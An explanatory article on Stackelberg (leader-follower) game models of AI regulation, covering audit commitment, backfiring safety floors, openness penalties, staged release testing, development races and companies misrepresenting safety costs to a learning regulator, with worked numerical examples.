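# Bi-level (Stackelberg) design of AI regulation and how well it fits frontier developers

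## The two-level model of regulation

A bi-level model treats regulation as a two-level game. A regulator sets a rule, and the companies under it respond in whatever way suits them. The regulator anticipates their response and picks the rule that leads to the outcome it prefers. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described a market with a leader and a follower in 1934. In AI regulation, the leader is a government or one of its agencies, and the follower is a developer, a company that builds AI systems.

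Companies may behave quite differently once a rule is in force than they did when the regulator wrote it. The bi-level model accounts for this by calculating how companies would respond to a rule. The calculation relies on some strong assumptions, and it is unclear how many of them hold for governments and the few companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### Who moves first and what each side knows

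Stackelberg's own example has two companies and no regulator. The companies sell the same good, and its price falls as their joint output rises. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2024) derives the general solution. As a numerical example, suppose the price starts 12 above the cost of making a unit and drops by 1 for every unit sold. If both companies choose their output at the same moment, as in Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one company instead chooses first, knowing how the other will react, it produces 6 units and earns 18, while the other produces 3 and earns 9. The leader's costs are the same in both cases, but it earns more in the second because it can anticipate the follower's reaction and choose first.

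The regulator needs much more information than the developer. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which the leader usually has complete knowledge of the follower's strategies, while the follower only observes the leader's decision and reacts. The regulator, as leader, therefore has to know what the developer would do under every rule it could write, whereas the developer only has to know the rule in force.

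The regulator's problem contains the developer's, because to judge a candidate rule the regulator must first work out the developer's best response, meaning the action that benefits the developer most under that rule. Only then can it evaluate the result. Candler and Norton's *Multi-level programming and development policy*, an early application to Mexican agriculture, divides economic policy in the same way, into a "behavioral" problem of forecasting reactions and a "policy" problem of choosing among the outcomes. In Pujara and Sinha's example, farmers overuse fertiliser and pollute land and water, so a government pays them to keep their use within a set range. To set the payment, the government has to know how much profit a farmer gives up by using less.

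The forecasting part corresponds in real time to an inner loop, in which developers adapt to a fixed rule. In the outer loop, the regulator observes how they adapted and revises the rule. The two loops stay distinct only under timescale separation, when one side finishes adapting before the other moves again. If a regulator amends its rule every few months but developers need a year to adjust, it never observes their best response to any version of the rule.

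### The formula

Write θ for the rule and ω for the developer's behaviour. The regulator's loss J(θ, ω) and the developer's loss L(θ, ω) each depend on both. In this notation, which Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, use for one of several published models of AI regulation, the regulator solves

min over θ of J(θ, ω*(θ)), where ω*(θ) is the ω that minimises L(θ, ω).

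The developer's behaviour, ω*(θ), changes with the rule θ that the regulator is considering. The best rule and the developer's response to it together form the Stackelberg equilibrium.

The standard solution to a simultaneous-move game is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The regulator compares J(θ, ω) across rules while holding ω fixed, and the developer compares its own options while holding the rule fixed. The Nash and Stackelberg solutions coincide in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, but usually differ in other games. Regulation is seldom zero-sum, since a serious accident can hurt both the regulator and the developer.

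Where the Stackelberg and Nash outcomes differ, the leader does at least as well in the Stackelberg outcome, because it can always announce the action it would have taken in the Nash equilibrium. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a version of this for two-player games, but finds that most of its conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. This is a problem for applying the model to regulation because, as *Bilevel optimization with sustainability perspective* (2024) notes, many real applications have one policy maker and several followers, whether companies, local authorities or consumers.

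The formula also does not settle which action the developer takes when two suit it equally well. The optimistic version of the model assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the pessimistic version assumes the opposite. Zhang and colleagues adopt the optimistic version. The choice can change the answer. Salas gives a small problem in which the optimistic leader has an exact best choice, while the pessimistic leader can get closer and closer to a good result but never reach it. Ties are also common in practice, because a rule no stricter than necessary leaves the follower indifferent between complying and not. In the tax models that Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein review in *Tax Compliance* (1998), a penalty equal to the evaded tax calls for auditing half of all low reports. At exactly that rate, a risk-neutral taxpayer does equally well by cheating or reporting honestly,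 so the prediction of honest reports depends on the tie going the authority's way. A cautious regulator would audit slightly more than the formula requires.

Bi-level problems are also hard to solve. Pujara and Sinha class them as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. A regulator comparing a handful of possible rules would probably find this a smaller obstacle than not knowing L.

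### An audit example

Suppose a developer chooses a safety effort x between 0 (none) and 1 (everything the regulator wants). Effort costs it 5x². The regulator audits at a rate q, and the developer expects to pay a fine of 20q(1−x), which grows with the audit rate and with the effort it left out. Its total cost is

L = 5x² + 20q(1−x).

An extra unit of effort costs the developer 10x and reduces its expected fine by 20q. The developer increases its effort until the two are equal, at 10x = 20q, so its best response is x = 2q. It makes no effort if there are no audits and full effort if the audit rate is 0.5 or more.

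The regulator bears a harm of 30 for each unit of missing effort and pays for its audits:

J = 30(1−x) + 100q².

A regulator that ignores the developer's response sets q = 0, because audits only add to its loss in this formula. The developer then sets x = 0, and the regulator loses 30.

A regulator that anticipates the developer's response substitutes 2q for x. Its loss becomes 30(1−2q) + 100q², or 30 − 60q + 100q², which is smallest when 200q = 60, so the best rule is q = 0.3. The developer responds with x = 0.6, and the regulator loses 12 from missing effort and 9 from audits, for a total of 21. Auditing at q = 0.5 would bring full effort, but the loss from audits alone would be 25. The best rule therefore leaves some harm in place, because the audits needed to remove it would add more to the loss than they would save.

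| Situation | Audit rate | Effort | Regulator's loss | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator ignores the response | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Regulator commits to the best rule | 0.3 | 0.6 | 21 | 4.2 |
| Regulator insists on full effort | 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| Developer believes the announcement, regulator then skips the audits | 0 | 0.6 | 12 | 1.8 |

The simultaneous-move game ends in the top row. Whatever effort the regulator expects from the developer, fewer audits cost less, so it does none. The developer therefore expects no audits and makes no effort.

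### Why the result rests on commitment

The bottom row of the table shows that the regulator has a reason to abandon its announced audits. Once the developer has made its effort of 0.6, auditing at 0.3 adds 9 to the regulator's loss without changing that effort. Skipping the audits therefore cuts the loss from 21 to 12. A developer that can work this out will not believe the announcement and will make no effort, which returns the regulator's loss to 30. The regulator can achieve the loss of 21 only if it has commitment, the ability to keep to an announced rule when it would later prefer to drop it.

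Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic treatment is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In its two-period version, people act in the first period on what they expect policy to be in the second. The best plan made in advance accounts for the later policy's effect on those earlier decisions. By the second period the decisions have already been made, so a government choosing afresh ignores that effect. The audit example has the same structure. In advance, raising q changes the regulator's loss at a rate of 200q − 60, where the −60 is the value of the extra effort that a higher audit rate induces. Once the effort has been chosen, the −60 drops out and the rate is 200q, which is the cost alone.

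Kydland and Prescott illustrate the problem with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not build dams or levees. People expect the government to protect them anyway if enough of them move in, so they build houses, and the government then builds the defenses. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everybody copy it, but people would invent less if they expected the government to allow this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for the pair's Nobel prize, stresses that the problem can arise even when a fully informed government shares its citizens' goals and nothing unforeseen happens.

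Tax authorities face almost the same problem as the regulator in the audit example. *Optimal Tax Enforcement* (McCubbin, 2004), a review written at the US Treasury, describes a rule under which the authority audits everyone who reports an income below some cutoff and nobody above it. Everyone with an income below the cutoff then reports truthfully, so the authority audits only honest people. Those audits waste money once the returns are in, but people would underreport if they expected the authority to skip them. McCubbin points out that the US Internal Revenue Service had made it a goal to reduce audits that produce no change in the tax due. That goal penalises the agency if its audits deter cheating.

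The extreme result of zero audits comes from the simplifying assumption that the regulator gains nothing from an audit except deterrence. If the regulator also counts fines as income, it has a reason to audit a little even after the effort is spent, and the game without commitment settles at an audit rate of about 0.08 and a loss of about 24.3. With commitment, the same regulator would audit at a rate of about 0.29 and lose about 18.6. In the revenue-raising tax models that Andreoni and colleagues review, an authority without commitment also audits, and taxpayers under-report by just enough to make auditing worth its cost. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, even found a contract setting in which audits are more likely without commitment than with it. The fact that a regulator carries out audits therefore does not show that it can commit.

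A regulator may not benefit from committing to an enforcement policy in advance. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, studied cases in which catching an offender also repairs part of the harm, as when a polluter has to pay for the clean-up. An enforcer that waits can fit its investigation to the severity of the offence, and the offender holds back because a larger offence draws a harder investigation. The enforcer does better as leader or as follower than in simultaneous play, and when the sanction is low enough it does best as follower. Their enforcer can commit only to one uniform level of investigation, which weakens the case for leading. The finding is still relevant to AI, but waiting makes sense only for reversible failures, such as a faulty product that a company can withdraw, and not for irreversible ones, such as the publication of a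 dangerous model's weights.

Governments have found ways to commit themselves to future policy. According to the Royal Swedish Academy, the central bank reforms that many countries undertook from the early 1990s grew out of research begun by Kydland and Prescott. For audits, *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can reach the full-commitment result by handing audit policy to a manager and rewarding the manager on publicly observable totals. The manager then has a reason to carry out audits that the government would be tempted to cancel.

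Adjusting policy from experience is a poor substitute for committing to a rule. Kydland and Prescott examined the usual practice of estimating how people behave, choosing the best policy for that estimate, and estimating again when behaviour changes. In some of their models, this process never settled and made the economy less stable. In most, it settled on a policy that was best at each moment given the circumstances but worse overall than a good fixed rule. In the audit example, a regulator that took last year's effort as given would cancel its audits in the first year. An outer loop helps only if the regulator learns how effort responds to the audit rate, not just the current level of effort.

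### What the model takes for granted

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. There are few of them because most of the expense comes before any revenue. A company has to secure enormous numbers of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and scarce research staff before it knows whether the model will be any good. A company that falls behind also has trouble raising money for the next attempt.

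The small number of frontier developers matters because much of the enforcement literature assumes a large regulated population. McCubbin describes a scheme from Greenberg (1984) that nearly eliminates tax evasion by always auditing people with a record of repeated cheating. The scheme would fail if all taxpayers agreed to cheat, since the authority could not afford to audit everybody, but Greenberg assumed that such an agreement was too difficult to arrange. That assumption is much less safe for half a dozen companies than for millions of taxpayers.

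Five assumptions carry the audit example, and each of them can fail for frontier developers.

In the two-level model, the regulator moves first and commits to a strategy. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes leadership as a natural role for an inspector, who can announce a strategy and keep to it. But Leshem and Tabbach argue that an offender can also lead, by doing something visible and irrevocable before the enforcer has chosen a strategy. A developer does this when it releases a new kind of system before any rule covers it.

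In the two-level model, the regulator also knows the developer's payoffs or can learn them. Salas observes that one can read the whole bi-level problem as the leader's alone, with the follower present only as the leader's model of it. The regulator's model of the developer may be wrong. Suppose effort really costs the developer 10x², twice what the regulator believes, so the developer's best response is x = q. The regulator announces q = 0.3, expects an effort of 0.6 and gets 0.3. Its loss is 30, the same as with no audits. Had it known the true cost, it would have announced q = 0.15 and lost 27.75.

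The developer in the example is myopic, meaning it minimises its cost under the present rule without considering future ones. A non-myopic developer also considers how its behaviour affects future rules. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, point out that such a player may accept a worse result now to mislead a leader that is still learning. When there are only a few developers, each supplies a large share of the evidence the regulator learns from, so each has more to gain by shaping it.

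The model assumes that behaviour is observable, because the fine of 20q(1−x) can be applied only if an audit reveals x. If the audit reveals only a stand-in, such as a test score or a completed form, the developer's cheapest option may be to game the requirement by meeting it as measured without delivering what it was meant to secure. The same problem arises when a rule applies only above a compute threshold, since a developer can plan around a set number of training operations. Tax records suggest how much visibility matters. Andreoni and colleagues report that in US audits of 1988 returns, the average taxpayer understated the tax due by $289, while the average for people with farm income, which nobody else reports to the tax authority, was $1,058.

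Finally, in the formula the regulator alone chooses the rule θ, and the developer controls only ω. But the developer in the example pays 4.2 under the best rule and nothing if there are no audits, so it would gain from any campaign that ended the audits for less than 4.2. The regulator's loss would then rise from 21 to 30.

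## Equilibrium models of AI regulation

In several formal models of AI regulation, everyone knows the developers' payoffs and every developer best-responds. The regulator therefore does not have to find out how developers will react, but a rule may still do no good once they have reacted. In one of the models, a rule that every company obeys makes AI systems less safe.

### Choosing who leads

Zhang and colleagues argue that a Stackelberg game fits AI regulation better than a game with simultaneous moves. A Nash equilibrium treats both sides alike, but an agency and a company have different roles and decide at different times. A company that picks its business strategy to maximise profit under existing rules also behaves as the theory expects a follower to.

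Zhang and colleagues' framework has two settings, which differ in who leads. In civil uses such as product recommendations, companies lead and the regulator responds, because regulators struggle to foresee where the technology is going, companies need room to experiment, and a bad recommendation does little harm. In medicine, finance, autonomous driving and the military, the regulator leads, because a wrong decision may be irreversible and companies do not bear all the harm it causes. They also add a second test, under which the regulator leads once a system's capability passes some threshold. The two tests can conflict, for example when a highly capable model recommends products, since its use puts it in the company-led setting and its capability puts it in the regulator-led one. Zhang and colleagues note the four combinations the tests produce but do not rank them.

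A company can take the leading role from the government by releasing a new technology first. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) examines games in which two players choose among AI technologies and a regulator chooses the design of the market. In one bargaining game, one player, Alice, releases a new technology. If the regulator kept its original design, Alice would use the technology and the regulator's measure of fairness would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to a design under which nobody uses the new technology, but the switch helps Alice and hurts the other player. The paper calls this a "Poisoned Apple". Players can exploit the regulator in this way because it always responds optimally, which makes it predictable. Across more than 50,000 comparisons, a new release often helped one player and hurt the other. In up to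 about three in ten of those cases, the regulator changed the market because of a technology that then went unused.

Zhang and colleagues optimistically assume that a developer who is indifferent between options chooses the one the regulator prefers. This assumption matters little when the developer is indifferent only at one exact setting of the rule, because the regulator can make the rule slightly stricter. Near-ties are a bigger problem, because a small error in the regulator's estimate of the developer's payoffs can mean that the developer chooses an option the regulator doesn't want.

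The framework has one follower, and Zhang and colleagues do not compute an equilibrium for it, so it makes no prediction about any particular rule. The models below do, although several take the rule as given and never specify the regulator's loss. Readers can use those models to compare the outcomes of different rules, but must decide for themselves which rule is best.

### How a weak safety floor can backfire

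*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes how two companies respond to regulation: a general developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the general developer brings the model to a safety level g, and finally the specialist raises it to a level s. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

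In the simplest version, safety is the only attribute that matters to customers. The profits are

general developer: δrs − c₀g²

specialist: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

where r is the revenue per unit of final safety, δ is the general developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ are cost factors. The squares mean that each further unit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose revenue is 2 per unit of safety, the companies split it equally, and both cost factors are 1. The general developer then earns s − g² and the specialist earns s − (s − g)². The calculation starts with the specialist because it moves last. It adds safety until adding more would cost more than it earns, which happens at 0.5 units regardless of how much safety the general developer supplied. The general developer therefore knows that each unit it supplies will raise final safety by one unit, so it also stops at 0.5. Final safety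 is 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.9, which the product already exceeds. The general developer now knows that the specialist must deliver 0.9 even if it starts from nothing. By supplying no safety, the general developer earns 0.9 instead of 0.75. The specialist pays 0.81 to reach the floor and keeps a profit of 0.09, so it still participates. The requirement therefore lowers final safety from 1.0 to 0.9.

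The same thing happens at every floor between 0.75 and 1. Below 0.75, the general developer earns more by still supplying 0.5, so the floor changes nothing. At exactly 0.75, the developer earns the same either way, and final safety is 1.0 if it breaks the tie in the regulator's favour and 0.75 if it does not. An optimistic regulator would consider this floor harmless, while a pessimistic one would expect it to cut the product's safety by a quarter.

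The regulator can fix the problem by adding a second floor that requires the general developer to supply at least 0.5. The specialist then adds its usual 0.5, and final safety returns to 1.0. A floor of 0.39 on the general developer would also be enough. With that floor, supplying only the minimum and relying on the specialist's obligation earns the general developer slightly less than 0.75, so it voluntarily returns to 0.5.

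| Rule | General developer supplies | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Specialist 0.9, general developer 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 0 |
| Specialist 2, general developer 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with squared costs, some floors on the specialist backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. These floors always lie just below the unregulated level of safety, and their range narrows as the general developer's share shrinks. When that share is 20%, floors from 0.9 to 1 backfire in the example. A regulator could easily set a floor in this range by writing current practice into law with a little slack.

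A safety floor can still backfire, lowering safety, when the companies renegotiate how they split revenue. In the example Laufer and colleagues use for their proof, revenue is 1 per unit and unregulated safety is 0.5. With a floor of 0.49, the split that maximises the companies' joint profit gives the general developer about 88% of the revenue instead of half, and final safety still drops to 0.49. They also solved 49,686 games in which companies choose performance as well as safety, and found backfiring under all three bargaining rules they tried. In a separate illustration with three specialists, a floor of 1.2 on the specialists lowered safety in two of the three domains.

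In the example, a floor on the specialist above 1 cannot lower final safety, which is only 1.0 without a floor, but it shifts profit to the general developer. At a floor of 2.25, the general developer supplies just enough safety to keep the specialist from leaving, and it earns 1.69 while the specialist earns nothing. This outcome depends on another tie, because a specialist that earns nothing does equally well by leaving. With a floor above 4, no division of the work is profitable for both companies, so the product isn't made.

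Safety floors on both companies can raise both companies' profits. An extra unit of safety brings in 2, but the company that pays for it receives only 1, so each invests too little even from a purely commercial point of view. A mutual promise to invest more would not hold, because the specialist would gain by breaking it once the general developer had invested. Floors of 1 and 2 enforce the higher investment. Final safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.75 to 1, which gives the highest joint profit these payoffs allow. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. The table also shows a less cooperative reason, which is that the general developer would gain even more from a strict floor that applied only to its customers.

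### Penalties that are too small for what they ask

In the floor model, a company either complies or leaves the market. Under many real rules, it can also pay the penalty and continue without complying. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) includes that option in a game about open-source AI. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but regulators and companies disagree about how open a model must be to qualify.

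Openness in the game runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that anyone can obtain and use every component of the model without restriction. The regulator sets a threshold θ and a penalty p, which the general developer pays if its model is less open than θ. The general developer then chooses how open to make the model, and a specialist decides how much to improve it. Greater openness makes the specialist's improvements cheaper. It also saves the general developer some hosting costs and improves the developer's reputation, but it reduces what the developer can charge and raises the cost of preparing the release.

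The general developer keeps the model closed if

p < θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁],

where α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work, δ is the general developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is the reputational gain from openness, and c is the hosting cost. The bracket is what the company gives up for each unit of openness. If performance stays the same, a threshold twice as high therefore needs a penalty twice as large.

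If the penalty is below that level, the general developer pays it and keeps the model as closed as before, and the specialist gets a smaller share of the revenue in the bargaining. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the general developer withdraws the model. A regulator that wants more openness can therefore do harm by raising only the threshold.

The effect of a well-matched rule depends on the model's initial performance. When initial performance is 0.1, the companies earn 0.047 and 0.049 without regulation, and the model stays almost fully closed. Some combinations of threshold and penalty increase openness, performance and both companies' profits, because a weak model gains a lot from the specialist's work. When initial performance is 1, a higher threshold still increases openness and performance, but it transfers profit from the general developer to the specialist.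 Frontier developers are closer to the second case, so they have more reason to resist such a rule.

Qiu and colleagues point out that companies may aim for an official threshold even when the penalty for missing it is trivial, particularly if they expect competitors to meet it. They also treat openness and performance as good in themselves and leave out safety risks. This omission is serious for the most capable models, because the main argument against making them open is that anyone can misuse a model whose weights are public.

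### Testing before approval

The models above assume that the regulator knows the developer's beliefs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) relaxes this assumption. In its model, a single developer has a new system, and it is uncertain how harmful the system is. The developer is at least as optimistic about the system as the regulator, but the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is. Both can learn more if the developer first releases the system to a limited group of users. After this test, the developer can release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

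Economists' usual remedy for harm to third parties is a tax equal to the harm. The tax works perfectly if the developer pays for damage after it occurs and shares the regulator's beliefs, but not if their beliefs differ. Suppose each user is willing to pay 10 for the system, the regulator expects each user to cause 15 of harm to others, and the developer expects 6. The developer expects to earn 10 per user and pay 6 in tax, so it releases a system that the regulator would keep off the market.

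The regulator could instead charge its own estimate of 15 in advance. That would stop this release but would not produce a test of the right size. The ideal test size increases with the ratio of the expected benefit of a later full release to the expected harm from each test user. An optimistic developer overestimates this ratio, so it wants a test that is too large. If the chance of learning something grows with the square root of the number of testers, a developer whose ratio is twice the regulator's wants four times as many testers, up to the number that guarantees a result. A tax could correct for this only if the regulator knew the developer's beliefs, and the developer would misreport them if it expected to pay less by sounding pessimistic.

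Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator can achieve the best outcome with two decisions about how many people may use the system. The regulator first either permits full release or caps the number of test users. After seeing the results, it either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal. The regulator can set the cap from its own beliefs alone, because a developer at least as optimistic as the regulator always wants to sell as many licences as the cap allows.

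The mechanism also avoids the commitment problem that undermines announced audits, because the planned choice still looks best to the regulator when it makes its second decision after the test.

The regulator still needs to know a good deal, including how much users value the system and how much a test of a given size is likely to reveal. The test results must also be public and honest. In the model, the developer cannot train a system to behave well during the test or choose users who are unlikely to find faults. The first release must also be reversible. Otherwise, the two stages become a single decision to allow or forbid the system based on what the regulator already believes.

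### When developers compete with each other

In all of these games, each company responds to the rule and to a partner. Rivals complicate matters, because each developer's best response then depends on what the others do. The regulator can no longer calculate one company's best response to a rule θ. It has to find a set of actions, one for each developer, such that

ωᵢ* minimises Lᵢ(θ, ωᵢ, ω₋ᵢ*) for every developer i,

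where ω₋ᵢ* stands for the actions of all the others. The inner problem has become a Nash equilibrium among the developers, and the regulator chooses θ by comparing these equilibria.

Competition between developers can greatly change the fine a regulator should set. Suppose a safety test costs a developer 4, and the regulator fines any developer that skips it. If the regulator considered one developer in isolation, it would set the fine just above 4. But suppose there are two developers, and one that tests while its rival skips launches later and loses a further 5, of which the rival gains 2. If the fine is below 6, skipping is better whatever the rival does, so neither tests. If it is above 9, testing is always better. Between 6 and 9, each developer tests if it expects the other to test and skips if it expects the other to skip. Both testing and both skipping are then equilibria, and the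 fine alone does not determine which one occurs. An optimistic regulator, expecting both to test, would set the fine just above 6, while a pessimistic one would set it above 9.

Competition can also encourage safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one model provider that serves several competing firms, where accidents raise the firms' costs and safety investments lower them. Suppose two firms with partly substitutable products serve 10,000 customers, and each has a unit cost of 0.4, accidents included. Under one setting of Tsoy's profit formula, each earns 576 before paying for safety. If one firm's safety investment cuts its unit cost to 0.3, it earns 860 and its rival earns 514. If both firms make the same cut, each earns 784. A firm therefore gains 284 by investing alone but only 208 when both invest, because part of the lone investor's gain is business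 taken from its rival. As a result, the firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider may spend too little, since it does not receive the full value of its investment.

Tsoy finds that minimum safety levels for the provider or the firms increase investment rather than backfire, although very strict ones reduce profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues reach a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their using squared costs and leaving out competition and the details of bargaining. Given this disagreement, a regulator cannot assume that a weak minimum safety level for specialists will backfire, or that it will not. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

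Competition looks worse for safety when the first company to release gets most of the reward. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) considers two companies developing similar models whose quality rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The first to release takes 70% of the market. A company with no rival would release at time 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91 out of 1. With a rival, each company wants to release slightly earlier than the other. The undercutting stops at time 0.38, when quality is only 0.32 and going first is worth no more than going second. The best time for society, counting the harm from unsafe models, is 2.64. With three companies, the same calculation puts the first release even earlier, at about 0.17.

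The payoffs in Qi's model imply that one company releases early and the other late, although Qi concludes that both release at time 0.38. If they released together, each would earn about 0.15, whereas a company that let its rival release first and waited until 2.40 would earn about 0.21. Qi's prediction that releases will cluster therefore does not follow.

Qi argues that mandatory delays lower the quality of AI models. Under such a rule, a company announces that its model is ready, freezes it, and waits for a fixed period before release. Qi argues that companies would announce earlier by exactly the length of the delay. With a delay of 0.2, they would freeze their models at time 0.18, when quality is about 0.16, and release them at 0.38, the same time as without the rule.

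This does not follow from the payoffs either. The delay postpones every company's income by the same amount, so it reduces the payoffs from going first and going second by the same factor, which cancels when a company compares them. Companies would still freeze their models at 0.38, with a quality of 0.32, and release them at 0.58. A delay could lower quality if it hurt the second company more than the first, for example because an agency reviewed one model at a time and the second had to wait. A delay during which companies could keep improving their models would raise quality, as Qi accepts.

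The model supports a minimum quality standard more strongly than a tax equal to the harm. The standard directly forbids the early releases, while the tax moves the first release only from 0.38 to 0.78 because the reward for being first remains.

Companies may also race during development, before any release. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The paper considers a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development so that safety work can catch up. If the firms start tied, and one condition on how much they discount the future holds, the only equilibrium outcome is that both race permanently. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour a slower pace. But in one version of the model,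 a racing equilibrium survives even when safety research advances almost as fast as the maximum speed of AI development. A regulator that only funded safety research might therefore fail to stop the race.

### Direction and size

One consistent example is enough to refute a claim that something can never happen. The floor of 0.9 shows that a safety requirement can reduce safety even when every company complies, so a regulator cannot infer from full compliance that its rule has helped. Researchers can also use the models to establish the direction of an effect for a whole class of cases, as Laufer and colleagues do for every division of revenue between the two companies.

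These models cannot be used to estimate how large an effect would be. Converting the release times of 0.38 and 2.40 into months or years would require measuring how quickly additional development makes a model safer and how much of the market the first company captures. Qi chose illustrative values for both. In the floor model, no one has measured "one unit of safety" or the revenue it earns.

Even the direction of a floor's effect on safety can depend on the general developer's costs, which the regulator does not know. If safety costs the general developer twice as much as in the earlier example, with everything else unchanged, it supplies only 0.25 without regulation, and final safety is 0.75. A floor of 0.9 on the specialist still leads the general developer to supply nothing, but final safety rises to 0.9, whereas the same floor reduced safety in the earlier example. The general developer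 profits from the floor in both cases, so it has a reason to claim that its costs are high.

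## Theory of developers who know the regulator is learning

A regulator seldom knows what safety costs a developer. It can try to find out by setting a rule, watching the response and revising the rule. This works if the developer is myopic, because its behaviour then reflects its true costs. A developer that expects the revision may behave as if safety cost more than it does, so that the regulator asks for less.

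### Exaggerating the cost of safety

In the audit example, a safety effort of x costs the developer 5x², and at an audit rate of q it expects a fine of 20q(1−x). Suppose the regulator knows everything except the coefficient 5. It audits at a rate of 0.3, works out the developer's cost from the effort it observes, and then switches to the best audit rate for that cost. An honest developer makes an effort of 0.6, and the audit rate stays at 0.3. If the developer makes an effort of only 0.3, the regulator wrongly concludes that the developer's cost is 10x² and halves the audit rate to 0.15.

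| Situation | Audit rate | Effort | Regulator's loss | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest developer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 21 | 4.20 |
| Pretence, before the revision | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 | 4.65 |
| Pretence, after the revision | 0.15 | 0.15 | 27.75 | 2.66 |

The revision raises the developer's payoff from −4.20 to −2.66 and the regulator's loss from 21 to 27.75. Until then, the pretence costs the developer 0.45 a period. If each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before and the revision comes after n periods, the pretence pays when

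0.45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) < 1.54 × 0.9ⁿ,

where 1.54 is what the developer saves in each period after the revision. The condition holds for any n up to 14.

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, call this behaviour imitative deception. In their main example, rangers can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one of them. Attacking area 1 when it is unpatrolled is worth 3 to a type A poacher and 1 to a type B poacher. The type depends on black-market prices, and the rangers consider the two equally likely. Against type A, the rangers do best by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an expected payoff of 0. Against type B, they do best by splitting their time equally between the areas. A type A poacher can therefore raise its expected payoff to 1 by behaving like type B, because the rangers then split their time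 equally.

The rangers can discourage the pretence by changing how they patrol against type B. If they patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time, a real type B poacher prefers to attack area 2. A type A poacher would have to do the same to keep up the act, and it would lose by doing so, so it stops pretending. The rangers' average payoff is then just under 0.25, almost what they would get from honest poachers, compared with 0 under deception.

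A regulator could try the same thing by attaching to its lighter rule a condition that a low-cost developer would mind more than a high-cost one. To find such a condition, the regulator would need detailed knowledge of both kinds of developer. Gan and colleagues also prove that the leader's best set of offers is, in general, computationally hard to find, even approximately.

A simpler defence is for the regulator to refuse to learn. Suppose the regulator in the audit example thinks that costs of 5x² and 10x² are equally likely. If it learns naively, both kinds of developer appear to have high costs, and it loses 27.75 either way. If it announces an audit rate of 0.225 and never revises it, it loses about 24.9 on average, close to the 24.4 it would lose if it knew each developer's cost. Refusing to learn works less well in the poaching example, where the best single patrol plan earns the rangers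 0, no more than they get when the poacher deceives them.

The follower's deception can also benefit the leader. Gan and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation. The leader then commits to cooperating, the follower has to cooperate to keep up the pretence, and each loses 1 instead of 2. Similarly, a developer that feigned concern for safety and had to keep acting on it would benefit the public.

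### How far a developer can take the pretence

In Gan and colleagues' model, the follower can imitate only a limited list of types. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower claim any payoffs at all. The paper proves that in games with finitely many actions, the follower can always efficiently compute false payoffs that are optimal for it, or as close to optimal as it likes.

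In the crudest method, the follower picks the rule it wants and responds to every other rule in whatever way hurts the leader most. A leader might notice that no real payoffs could produce such behaviour. But Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can do just as well with responses that some set of payoffs would explain. So a regulator that only checks whether a developer's behaviour is consistent with some set of payoffs will not catch the deception.

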